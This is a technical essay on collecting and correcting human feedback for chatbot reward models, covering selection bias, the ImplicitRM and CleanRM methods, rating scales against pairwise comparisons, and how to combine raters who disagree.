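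The priors can also do harm. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the estimate with informative priors by 12.5. When dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond, the errors were 43 and 12.9 points. (The paper's abstract says the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points, but its table of results gives a range of 2.5 to 43, so the 25 is apparently a slip.)

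A developer can't choose between corrections by checking which one best predicts the feedback. A model that assumed equal response rates within each topic predicted the thumbs ratings almost as well as the model with informative priors, but its estimate of the true share was off by 26 points.

Even a perfect correction by topic would have limited value for training. The topics are groups of prompts, so all responses to a prompt get the same correction in log-odds, which doesn't help the policy choose between them. The correction can still help a developer measure how many users a chatbot satisfies, or find the topics on which it does badly.

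### Separating liking from acting

The problem is worse when users can only react positively. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or just had no use for a copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, ImplicitRM, to separate these cases by dividing responses into four groups.

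| | User inclined to act | User not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the response | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| User dislikes the response | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

Two small networks, built on the same frozen language model, make an estimate for every response. One estimates the probability p that the user likes it, and the other estimates the probability t that the user is inclined to act. If the user didn't copy a response, the probability that they liked it anyway is

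w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With p at 0.6 and t at 0.2, w is 0.55. The method uses w as the label for an uncopied response, where a simple classifier would use 0. A copied response gets a label of 1. The loss for the first network is

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The second network has a similar loss, in which the label for an uncopied response is the probability that the user was inclined to act but disliked the response. Training alternates between computing these labels and updating both networks. The first network becomes the reward model.

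Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with explicit scores, which they converted into likes and dislikes before hiding some of the likes. The one not yet described, PKU-SafeRLHF, labels responses by how harmful they are. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for a model that always predicts their average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
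|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM, first partial version | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, second partial version | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

One partial version ignores the possibility that users liked responses they didn't copy. The other freezes the network that estimates t. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which version is which, so the results show that both parts help but not which helps more.

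ImplicitRM also led to safer policies. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B and had another language model judge its answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, the judge rated 92.6% of its answers safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% after training with the model that counted silence as dislike. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 88.3% and 76.5%. A smaller Qwen3 model improved by a similar amount. However, these tests count any refusal as safe and don't measure whether the policy still helps with harmless requests.

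### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get from the true preferences. The proof requires the estimated probabilities of the four groups to be correct. Estimating them is the hard part, and the theorem doesn't show that the training procedure can do so accurately.

The copy data determine only the product of p and t. If users copy 30% of coding answers and 3% of stories, they may like the coding answers ten times as often. Or they may like both equally but copy code ten times as often because they need to paste it somewhere. Both explanations fit the data equally well but imply very different rewards.

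Swapping p and t throughout ImplicitRM's formulas leaves them unchanged, so the formulas don't favor either explanation, and the copy data can't determine which network has learned what people like. That must depend on something else, such as the networks' starting values or the knowledge already in the frozen language model. In the main tests, that language model was itself an existing reward model, which may have helped.

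The simulation didn't test whether ImplicitRM can separate the two explanations, because every liked response had the same chance of getting positive feedback. Suppose that chance is 30%. An ideal classifier that counts silence as dislike would predict 0.3 times the true probability of liking for every response. Its scores would be too low, which lowers R², but they would rank the responses correctly. A method could therefore raise its R² a lot just by learning the overall response rate.

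Freezing the network for t doesn't show that response rates vary between responses either, because a frozen network can't learn even a constant rate. Wang and colleagues take the resulting drop in R² as evidence of this variation, but a better comparison would have fitted a single rate for all responses. The gains in safety are harder to explain by a constant rate, since multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't change which response ranks first. They may come from how well each method learns from limited data.

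ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, it beat counting silence as dislike by about 0.65 in R² when users reacted to 10% of the responses they liked, and by 0.10 when they reacted to 90%. Real reactions can be much rarer than in the 10% case, as Meta's hearts were.

To separate p from t, a developer needs to assume something about response rates or collect another kind of data. Making the copy button more prominent for a random half of users would show how much t changes, but not its level, unless nearly everyone who liked an answer copied it when the button was more prominent. It is simpler to ask a random sample of users what they think of the answer.

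### Anchoring a large sample with a small random one

A random sample shows how common each opinion really is. The developer can compare this with the volunteered scores and calculate the response rate for each score:

P(posts | score) = P(score | posts) × P(posts) / P(score)

The first two terms on the right come from volunteered feedback, and the last comes from the random sample. Suppose the developer of the product with items A and B asks randomly chosen users of both to rate them. About 17.5% would give a five and 20% a three. Among the posted scores, 61.4% are fives and 4.7% are threes. Fives are 3.5 times as common among the posted scores as among users, and threes are 0.23 times as common, so people who would give a five are 15 times as likely to post as people who would give a three. The developer can then correct the scores of A and B separately, as well as those of items too obscure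 for the random sample to cover.

Schnabel and colleagues tried this with the Yahoo music data. They estimated the response rates from about 2,700 ratings of random songs, then used those rates to weight more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen. On the remaining ratings of random songs, the mean squared error of their recommender fell from 1.89 to 0.99.

In the simulated film data, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the response rates from smaller and smaller random samples, and weighting still beat no weighting even when the estimates were very poor. But the method assumes that the response rate depends only on the score. If people who would give a three are more likely to post about B than about A, the same weight for every three will be wrong for both.

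The Yahoo sample was also not fully random. Listeners joined the study by clicking a link, and the main analysis included only those who had already rated at least ten of the songs. The sample therefore shows what active raters think of random songs, but excludes people who never rate anything.

Without a random sample, a developer can try to predict who responds from known details about the users and items. Schnabel and colleagues did this in a simulated shop, where 290 online workers rated coats they had looked at and coats picked at random. Estimating the response rates from details such as the worker's age and the coat's color cut the squared error from 1.20 to 1.09. The improvement was much smaller than in the music data, although the datasets differ in other ways. This approach works only if the known details account for the link between opinion and responding. In chat they probably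 don't, because the user's opinion of the answer is a reason to respond.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a similar anchor to train reward models. Four of them also worked on ImplicitRM, and here they acknowledge that feedback alone generally can't identify the error rate of each response. Their method therefore requires a small set of correct labels. It gives each response two error rates: μ is the probability that a like appears in the data as a dislike, and ν is the probability of the reverse. If the recorded label is z, the estimate of the true label is

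(z − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

A missing copy is the special case where ν is 0 and 1 − μ is the response rate of satisfied users. A copy then counts as 1 divided by the response rate and a missing copy counts as 0, which is inverse-probability weighting again.

CleanRM trains a network to estimate the two error rates. It adjusts these rates until the estimated labels resemble the correct labels of similar responses, then uses them to correct the reward model's loss. Pan and colleagues tested it on the same three datasets as ImplicitRM. They flipped likes and dislikes at rates that varied between responses and kept correct labels for 5% of the training data.

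| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

These numbers are also R², but they aren't comparable with ImplicitRM's because the label errors were different. The second row is stronger evidence than the ImplicitRM tests that response-specific rates are worth estimating, because the rates actually varied in this simulation. Few correct labels were needed on UltraFeedback, where performance leveled off when they made up about 3% of the training data.

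The main comparison leaves out a reward model trained on the correct labels alone, so we can't tell how much the other 95% of the data contributed. Pan and colleagues also took their correct labels from the same pool as the rest of the data, but they suggest that developers could get such labels from targeted expert audits. An audit of suspicious responses isn't a random sample, and experts may disagree with users about what makes a good answer.

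### Asking a random sample of users

Asking a random sample of users for scores would remove the need for most of these assumptions, but some of them may not answer. If 80% answer and 80% of those are satisfied, the true share of satisfied users ranges from 64%, if everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, to 84%, if they were all satisfied. The width of this range always equals the share who didn't answer. In the example with 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, only 10% of users responded, so the range was 90 points wide.

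A lower answer rate is acceptable if satisfied and dissatisfied users are about equally likely to answer. The developer can check this by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer, perhaps with a shorter question or a payment, and comparing their scores with those of the original respondents.

The sample should also include conversations that users abandoned. An email might reach people who left before a pop-up appeared and people who never came back.

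A developer can ask some users for scores without spoiling the volunteered feedback. Askalidis and Malthouse found that after online retailers began emailing customers to ask for reviews, total reviews rose from about 30 to 38 a day and the average rating from 3.8 to 4.1. Reviews from people who came to the website on their own fell from 30 to 19 a day, but a comparison with the previous year suggests that they would have fallen anyway. The average rating in these reviews stayed at about 3.8. Chatbot users might react differently, because someone who has just answered a pop-up may not bother to click thumbs up or thumbs down. A developer should therefore collect the volunteered feedback from users who didn't see the pop-up.

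The random sample is enough by itself to measure a chatbot's average score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, as item B's do, the average of 1,000 random scores has a standard error of about 0.04. The volunteered feedback is still useful for training, because a reward model has to learn about many more kinds of responses than 1,000 scores can cover.

In that case, the developer should use the random sample to measure how selection differs between styles of response, since differences between prompts cancel out. Suppose 500 users score apologetic responses and 500 score plain responses to similar prompts, and about 80% of each group are satisfied. Comparing these scores with the thumbs on each style gives two estimates of log(a/b). If thumbs are plentiful, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. A style that doubles a/b gains 0.69 of unearned reward,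 which would be easy to detect. The developer could then subtract the difference from the reward for apologetic responses. A style that raises a/b by only 10% gains about 0.1, and the developer would need many thousands of scores to detect that reliably. With β at 0.1, even this small bonus would raise the style's share from 50% to about 72%.

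## Choosing between rating scales and comparisons

Asking a random sample of users addresses selection bias, but the developer still has to choose between ratings and comparisons, as with paid annotators. A rating shows how good a response seems, but it depends on the rater's cut points, which are where they divide one score from the next. A comparison mostly avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether either response is any good.

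### Designing a rating scale

Fewer people usually choose the top rating when a scale has more points. *Designing questionnaires* compares a scale from 0 to 10 with short verbal scales in a healthcare survey of 2,400 people. On a question about nurses, 80% chose the best of three labels, while only 48% gave a 10. The difference was smaller with four labels. On a question about whether they would return, 73% chose the best label and 67% gave a 10.

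Adding points to a rating scale helps only if people can use them consistently. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability (the share of variation in scores that isn't random error) was 0.64 to 0.67 for a four-point scale and 0.72 to 0.82 for an 11-point scale, after a correction for how people used the scale. But *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* finds that people couldn't reliably distinguish several of the low and middle points on a seven-point scale. It also cites the advice in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert, 2010) to use seven points for people with practice at questionnaires and five for the general public. By that advice, trained annotators could use seven points and chatbot users five.

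According to the literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, people choose the ends of a rating scale less often when every point has a verbal label, and most studies find that full labels also raise reliability. People are more inclined to agree with statements on fully labeled scales, but this matters little when the question is about quality, because there is no statement to agree with.

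Researchers still debate whether to include a midpoint. One problem is that a 3 out of 5 can mean either "average" or "I can't tell". A developer can separate the two by labeling the midpoint "acceptable" and adding a "can't judge" option. Removing the midpoint doesn't necessarily make ratings more extreme. If raters keep the same thresholds for giving a 1 or a 5, they will give a 2 or a 4 to responses that would have got a 3.

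Machine translation researchers have tried most of these formats. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field's main annual competition moved from five-point scales to rankings, then to scores from 0 to 100, and then to marking individual errors. The 0-to-100 score, which works like a slider, was reliable when each translation had at least 15 judgments, but as translation systems improved, it wrongly placed good human translations below machine output. A slider lets raters record finer distinctions, but each rater still decides what counts as a 70, and some may use only 0 and 100.

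Asking about separate attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, helps a developer see why a response was rated poorly, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The order of the questions may also matter. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, raters had to submit an overall choice before they saw the questions about attributes, so that they couldn't adjust the choice to fit their other answers.

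Raters can use a scale differently even when they are experts and have reference examples. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. They had a written description of each score and could look at examples at any time. The share of scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The experts didn't all rate the same paintings, but differences between paintings are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

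A single rater's cut points can also drift. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked online workers to rate the positivity of words and phrases on a nine-point scale, with examples for the middle and both ends. When workers rated the same term twice, they changed their score 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. They changed it more often when more time had passed. A developer who uses a common set of responses to estimate cut points should therefore re-estimate them from time to time.

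### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a rater's private judgment of a response is its quality, s, plus the rater's general leniency, b. When the rater compares two responses, the leniency cancels:

(s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂

Comparisons also remove the effect of the rater's cut points, because the rater never gives a score. In the earlier example, the average ratings of two good responses, with s = 2 and s = 3, differed by 0.30 points for the rater with narrow cut points and 0.41 for the rater with wide ones. If both raters compare the responses directly, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that each will choose the better one 73% of the time.

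In a comparison, a rater's leniency b cancels only if it is the same for both responses. A rater who is generous to long answers has a higher b for the longer response, so the comparison will be biased toward that response, just as ratings would be.

Comparisons are also subject to selection bias. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users see the same two responses. 200 think A is much better, 200 think A is slightly better, and 600 think B is slightly better. If 20% of the users with a strong preference vote and 5% of the others do, A gets 50 votes and B gets 30, although most users prefer B. Selection also affects which prompts and pairs appear in the data. If a developer collects comparisons only on coding questions, the reward model has to score poems without having been trained on any comparisons of poems.

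Comparisons can also distort preferences because raters may favor a response for its position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. However, their separate helpfulness ratings favored the second response by about as much, so stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomizing the order stops position from favoring either response on average.

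### Ties and preference strength

Allowing ties brings back a cut point, since each rater decides how small a difference counts as a tie. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an AI judge's choices with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, with one speaker and about 100 pairs per language. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they chose the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. Most of their disagreement was about whether a pair was a tie.

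How the developer handles ties also changes the reward. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a rater calls a tie unless one response seems better by more than 1. The ordered logit model predicts that the rater will choose A 50% of the time, call a tie 38% and choose B 12%. If the developer drops the ties, the odds for A are about 4 to 1, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.4. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each response, it learns a gap of 0.8. In both cases, the more ties raters call, the further the learned gap is from the true one.

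Forcing a choice avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties in HelpSteer2-Preference, partly to make annotators look closely at small differences. If many raters have to choose between two equally good responses, their votes should split about evenly, which the Bradley-Terry model correctly treats as a small gap in quality. But a single forced vote on such a pair is close to a coin flip, so forced choice needs several raters per pair or many similar pairs.

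A tie also doesn't show whether the responses were both good or both bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* replaces the single tie option with "both good" and "both bad", which gives the developer some of the information that a rating would.

Labels for preference strength, such as "slightly better" and "much better", record how large a difference seems to one rater. Plain choices show this only indirectly, through how often raters agree. But like points on a rating scale, strength labels can mean different things to different raters, so what one calls "much better" another may call "slightly better".

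Wang and colleagues tried to limit this by tying the labels to specific faults. Annotators were supposed to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and "much better" if only one response was correct. The annotators' agreement before filtering was still only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Best-worst choice

Another option is to show raters four items and ask for the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst, we know that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Two answers therefore settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. The usual score for an item is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst.

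Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst choice with their nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, collecting the same number of annotations for each method. They repeatedly split the annotations in half and checked how closely the two halves' rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choice reached 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations.

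The advantage was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst choice and only 0.17 with ratings.

The savings may not carry over to chatbot responses. A best-worst annotation involves reading four items and a rating involves reading one, so reaching 0.95 took 12 readings per item with best-worst choice and ten with ratings. This hardly matters for single words, but reading takes most of the time when each response is several paragraphs long. The five pairs from each annotation also aren't independent, because a rater who misreads one response and wrongly calls it the best can get three pairs wrong at once.

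Best-worst choice therefore suits short responses, or cases where the developer already wants several responses to each prompt. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses it with language models as annotators, which read quickly.

### Turning ratings into pairs

A developer can turn ratings into pairs by treating the response with the higher score as the winner. This works badly when scores cluster at the top, because two responses that both got a 5 can't be ranked. In the earlier example with s = 2 and s = 3, the rater with narrow cut points would give both responses the same score 74% of the time, compared with 33% for the rater with wide cut points. The conversion loses the most information about good responses, which matter most when training the policy.

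About 27% of response pairs in HelpSteer2 had equal helpfulness scores. Annotators consistently preferred one response in nearly half of those pairs, so converting the ratings to comparisons misses a consistent preference in about one in eight of all pairs.

The conversion is worse when different people rated the two responses. Suppose two responses are equally good, with s = 1, and the rater with narrow cut points scores the first while the rater with wide cut points scores the second. The first response gets the higher score 58% of the time and the second 27%. If the developer assigns raters at random, these errors mostly add noise. But if one annotation company rated all of one model's responses and a company with more generous raters rated all of another model's, the reward model could learn to favor the second model's style.

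### Why ratings and comparisons can disagree

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues reported that ratings and comparisons of the same responses disagreed about 60% of the time. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. One group of 13 online workers rated each response individually on a scale of 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each response or pair.

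For the main analysis, Bansal and colleagues used three of the four judgments. They averaged the three ratings of each response, rounded the result, and checked which response in the pair scored higher. For the comparisons, they took the majority vote. They counted the two formats as agreeing only if both gave the same result, out of three possible results.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
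|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed on 59.4%. For GPT-3.5, which judged about 42,000 pairs, the disagreement was 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

However, ratings and comparisons produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

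Much of the disagreement may be noise. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons matched 63% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. But each format's labels combined three judgments, so they should have matched more often if the format made no difference.

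Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. First, the responses were often close in quality. When both formats produced a winner, the two responses' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they didn't. Second, people look for different things in each format. In one example, neither response followed complicated instructions for writing a question. Raters gave one response a 4 and the other, which broke more of the rules, a 2. The lower-rated response won the comparison, and one annotator explained that it "manages to make a riddle" while the other was boring.

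Because different people used each format, some of the disagreement may also reflect differences between the groups. Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate both responses from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both sets were ratings, so the disagreement must have come from noise, ties or the effect of seeing the responses side by side.

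The format people used to judge responses also affected which reward model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. People judged the chosen responses against those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared the responses, the win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the responses, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5 points and the comparison model by 4.3. A developer who tests reward models with only one format may therefore favor the one trained on that format.

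### Both formats on the same responses

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the same annotators score two responses on a five-point scale, then choose one of six preference strengths or say that neither response was valid. The two kinds of labels agreed much more closely than in the earlier study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the preference labels. This isn't surprising, because annotators had just rated the responses when they compared them, and the researchers filtered out the labels with the most disagreement.

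They then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then ratings turned into pairs | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well, as long as the reward model used the strength labels effectively, which the section after next explains. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the highest score, but turning the ratings into pairs for the second stage did not improve the score. This suggests that the comparisons contained information the ratings lacked. Extrapolating the change from the first stage to the second raised the best score to 94.1.

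These differences are small, so the case for combining the formats is plausible but not strong. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues also reported whichever of several saved versions of each model scored best on that same test. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the test, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, only 0.3 above the ratings model.

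The evidence against converting ratings is stronger. Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Before this training, the model scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses, and 55.7 on Arena Hard, a similar test with more difficult prompts. Training on real comparisons raised the AlpacaEval score to 40.4 but lowered the Arena Hard score to 52.8. Training on converted ratings lowered both, to 32.6 and 47.7.

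### Agreement and cost

The painting study is the most careful recent comparison of agreement between raters, because the same experts judged the same paintings in both formats. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into pairwise preferences and compared them with that expert's direct choices. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and 28.7% when they rated them. Agreement beyond chance was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings. The experts always did the ratings first, so familiarity with the paintings may have slightly increased agreement in the comparisons.

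Zhao and colleagues also ranked the paintings by each expert's judgments. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each comparison ranking used 612 judgments and each rating ranking used 50, but they found that comparisons kept their advantage when both formats had the same number of judgments. The experts spent a total of about 108 hours on comparisons and seven on ratings.

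Comparisons take much less work when training a reward model, because the developer usually compares only responses to the same prompt. One comparison replaces two ratings when a prompt has two responses, but ten responses form 45 possible pairs, and the developer has to choose which of them to compare.

A single comparison can also be quicker than a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this when they had people judge how well captions matched images, though the study had only eight raters. The raters also agreed more when comparing. A model trained on comparisons ranked captions almost as well (rank correlation 0.804) as one trained on the same number of ratings (0.812).

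Song and colleagues found a smaller benefit in translation. They had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two translations side by side, or just say which of two was better and by how much.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
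| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing without marking errors barely improved agreement, but it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Marking errors side by side improved agreement the most. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked it in both 68% of the time if they saw the translations together, but only 27% of the time if they saw them separately. Asking annotators to identify faults before they choose may therefore be worthwhile for difficult material.

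AI judges also seem to do better with comparisons. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tests whether AI judges can predict how people rated their emotional reactions to news. A scale built from five judges' comparisons put pairs of reactions in the right order 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores from 1 to 7 did.

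People who want different things will disagree whether they rate responses or compare them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long reports, and any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

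### Which format to use

The best default for training a reward model with paid annotators is a forced comparison with strength labels, where several annotators judge each pair and see the two responses in random order. If the budget allows, the annotators should also rate both responses, since they have already read them. Developers need ratings to measure user satisfaction or to choose fine-tuning examples that meet a minimum standard of quality.

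A developer can also use a few ratings to put comparisons on a meaningful scale. Zhao and colleagues picked paintings that experts had consistently rated 2, 3 or 4, and used them as fixed points when converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

The table assumes that the developer has already dealt with selection and real disagreement, which none of these formats removes.

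| Format | Distortions it removes | Distortions it keeps or adds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with five to seven labeled points | Some crowding at the ends, compared with thumbs or three-point scales | Leniency, cut points and drift | Measuring satisfaction or filtering by absolute quality |
| Slider or 0-to-100 score | Forced ties between similar responses | Leniency, cut points and drift | Many raters per response |
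| Forced pairwise choice | Overall leniency and cut points | Position effects; near-random votes on close pairs | Quick judgments with several raters per pair |
| Pairwise choice with ties | Overall leniency; random votes on close pairs | Each rater's threshold for a tie | Responses that are often equivalent, ideally with "both good" and "both bad" |
| Pairwise choice with strength | Overall leniency | Each rater's use of the strength labels | Training a reward model with trained annotators |
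| Best-worst choice among four | Overall leniency and cut points | Errors that affect several pairs at once; more reading | Short responses, or AI annotators |
| Ratings turned into pairs | Overall leniency, if one person rated both responses | Ties at the top; mixed cut points if different people rated them | Only when new comparisons are unavailable |
| Ratings and comparisons together | Ties at the top; the missing absolute level | Cut points in the ratings and strength labels | High-value data where accuracy justifies the extra time |

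## Combining raters who disagree

Suppose 55% of raters give response C a 5 and 45% give it a 1, while everyone gives response D a 4. The raters all use the scale the same way and rate sincerely, so there is no error to correct. C's mean rating is 3.2, 0.8 points below D's. But if the same raters compare the two responses, 55% choose C.

The choice of number greatly affects the policy. Suppose the reference policy produces C and D equally often and β is 0.1. A policy trained on the means gives D more than 99.9% of the time. C wins 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.2 in its favor, and a policy trained on that gap gives C 88% of the time.

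Neither number shows that C divides people. A response would also have a mean of 3.2 if 80% of raters gave it a 3 and 20% gave it a 4, and a response that everyone finds slightly better than D could also win 55% of comparisons.

### Rules for combining scores

| Rule | C | D | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | 4 | D |
| Median | 5 | 4 | C |
| Mean without the top and bottom 20% of scores | 3.3 | 4 | D |
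| Majority of comparisons | 55% | 45% | C |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | D |

The mean ranks D above C because C's critics rate it three points lower than D, while its fans rate it only one point higher. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 4 as three times as important as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how the raters feel.

The median is the middle score, so a few careless raters barely affect it. But if every rater gives either a 5 or a 1, the median drops from 5 to 1 when the share giving a 5 falls from 51% to 49%. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores. It also limits the effect of careless raters, but a minority of 45% is too large to treat as outliers, and trimming more heavily only moves the result toward the median.

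Keeping only the three scores that agree most, as Nvidia's researchers did for HelpSteer2, can hide disagreement altogether. If five people score C, at least three must give the same score, so this procedure would record a unanimous 5 about 59% of the time and a unanimous 1 the other 41%.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training discards the size of the majority, so a 55% majority counts the same as a 95% majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training on such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

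### Adjusting for each rater's habits

Developers often standardize scores before combining them. If m is the mean of a rater's scores and d is their standard deviation, a score s becomes

(s − m) / d

Standardizing each rater's scores removes differences in leniency and spread, but it assumes that all raters scored equally good responses on average. Suppose one rater scores a weak model's responses 1, 2 and 3, while another scores a strong model's responses 3, 4 and 5. Standardizing turns both sets into −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This erases the true two-point difference between the sets, so the reward model is trained to score the first rater's 3 as highly as the second rater's 5.

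The best protection is to assign raters in a way that leaves less to correct. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations and simulated repeated evaluations to see which designs gave stable rankings. They strongly recommend having the same rater score every system's output for a given input. They only weakly recommend standardizing ratings, because it helped most in designs they advise against. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found in simulations with real translation data that including unusually good or bad systems could also change the rankings.

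A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of responses and the severity of raters together. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses,

log(P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the response's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the attribute, and τ_c is the threshold between scores c and c + 1. This model is closely related to the cut-point model. If the two raters in the last example had also scored some of the same responses and given them similar scores, the model would estimate that they were equally severe and keep the two-point difference. If no shared responses link the raters, either directly or through other raters, the model can't distinguish a strict rater from a batch of bad responses.

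This version gives all raters the same thresholds, so it corrects for severity but not for narrow cut points. Separate thresholds for each rater would correct for both but require more scores per person. AI raters need the same corrections. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from people in both severity and use of the scale.

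The Rasch model gives each response a single quality, so it would assign C a middling quality and give its actual scores a very low probability. Scores that remain improbable after the adjustment for severity are a sign of real disagreement.

Many raters score too few responses for reliable estimates of their habits. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with this by fitting a line for each rater that converts the reward model's output into that person's scores, then moving the line's slope and offset toward the average rater's. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

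τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. With few ratings, V is large and the average dominates. Among 1,394 PRISM participants, who scored responses from 0 to 100, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with Raj's method. It beat the shared line once it had five ratings per person, while separate lines needed 20. Predictions got worse for 28% of raters.

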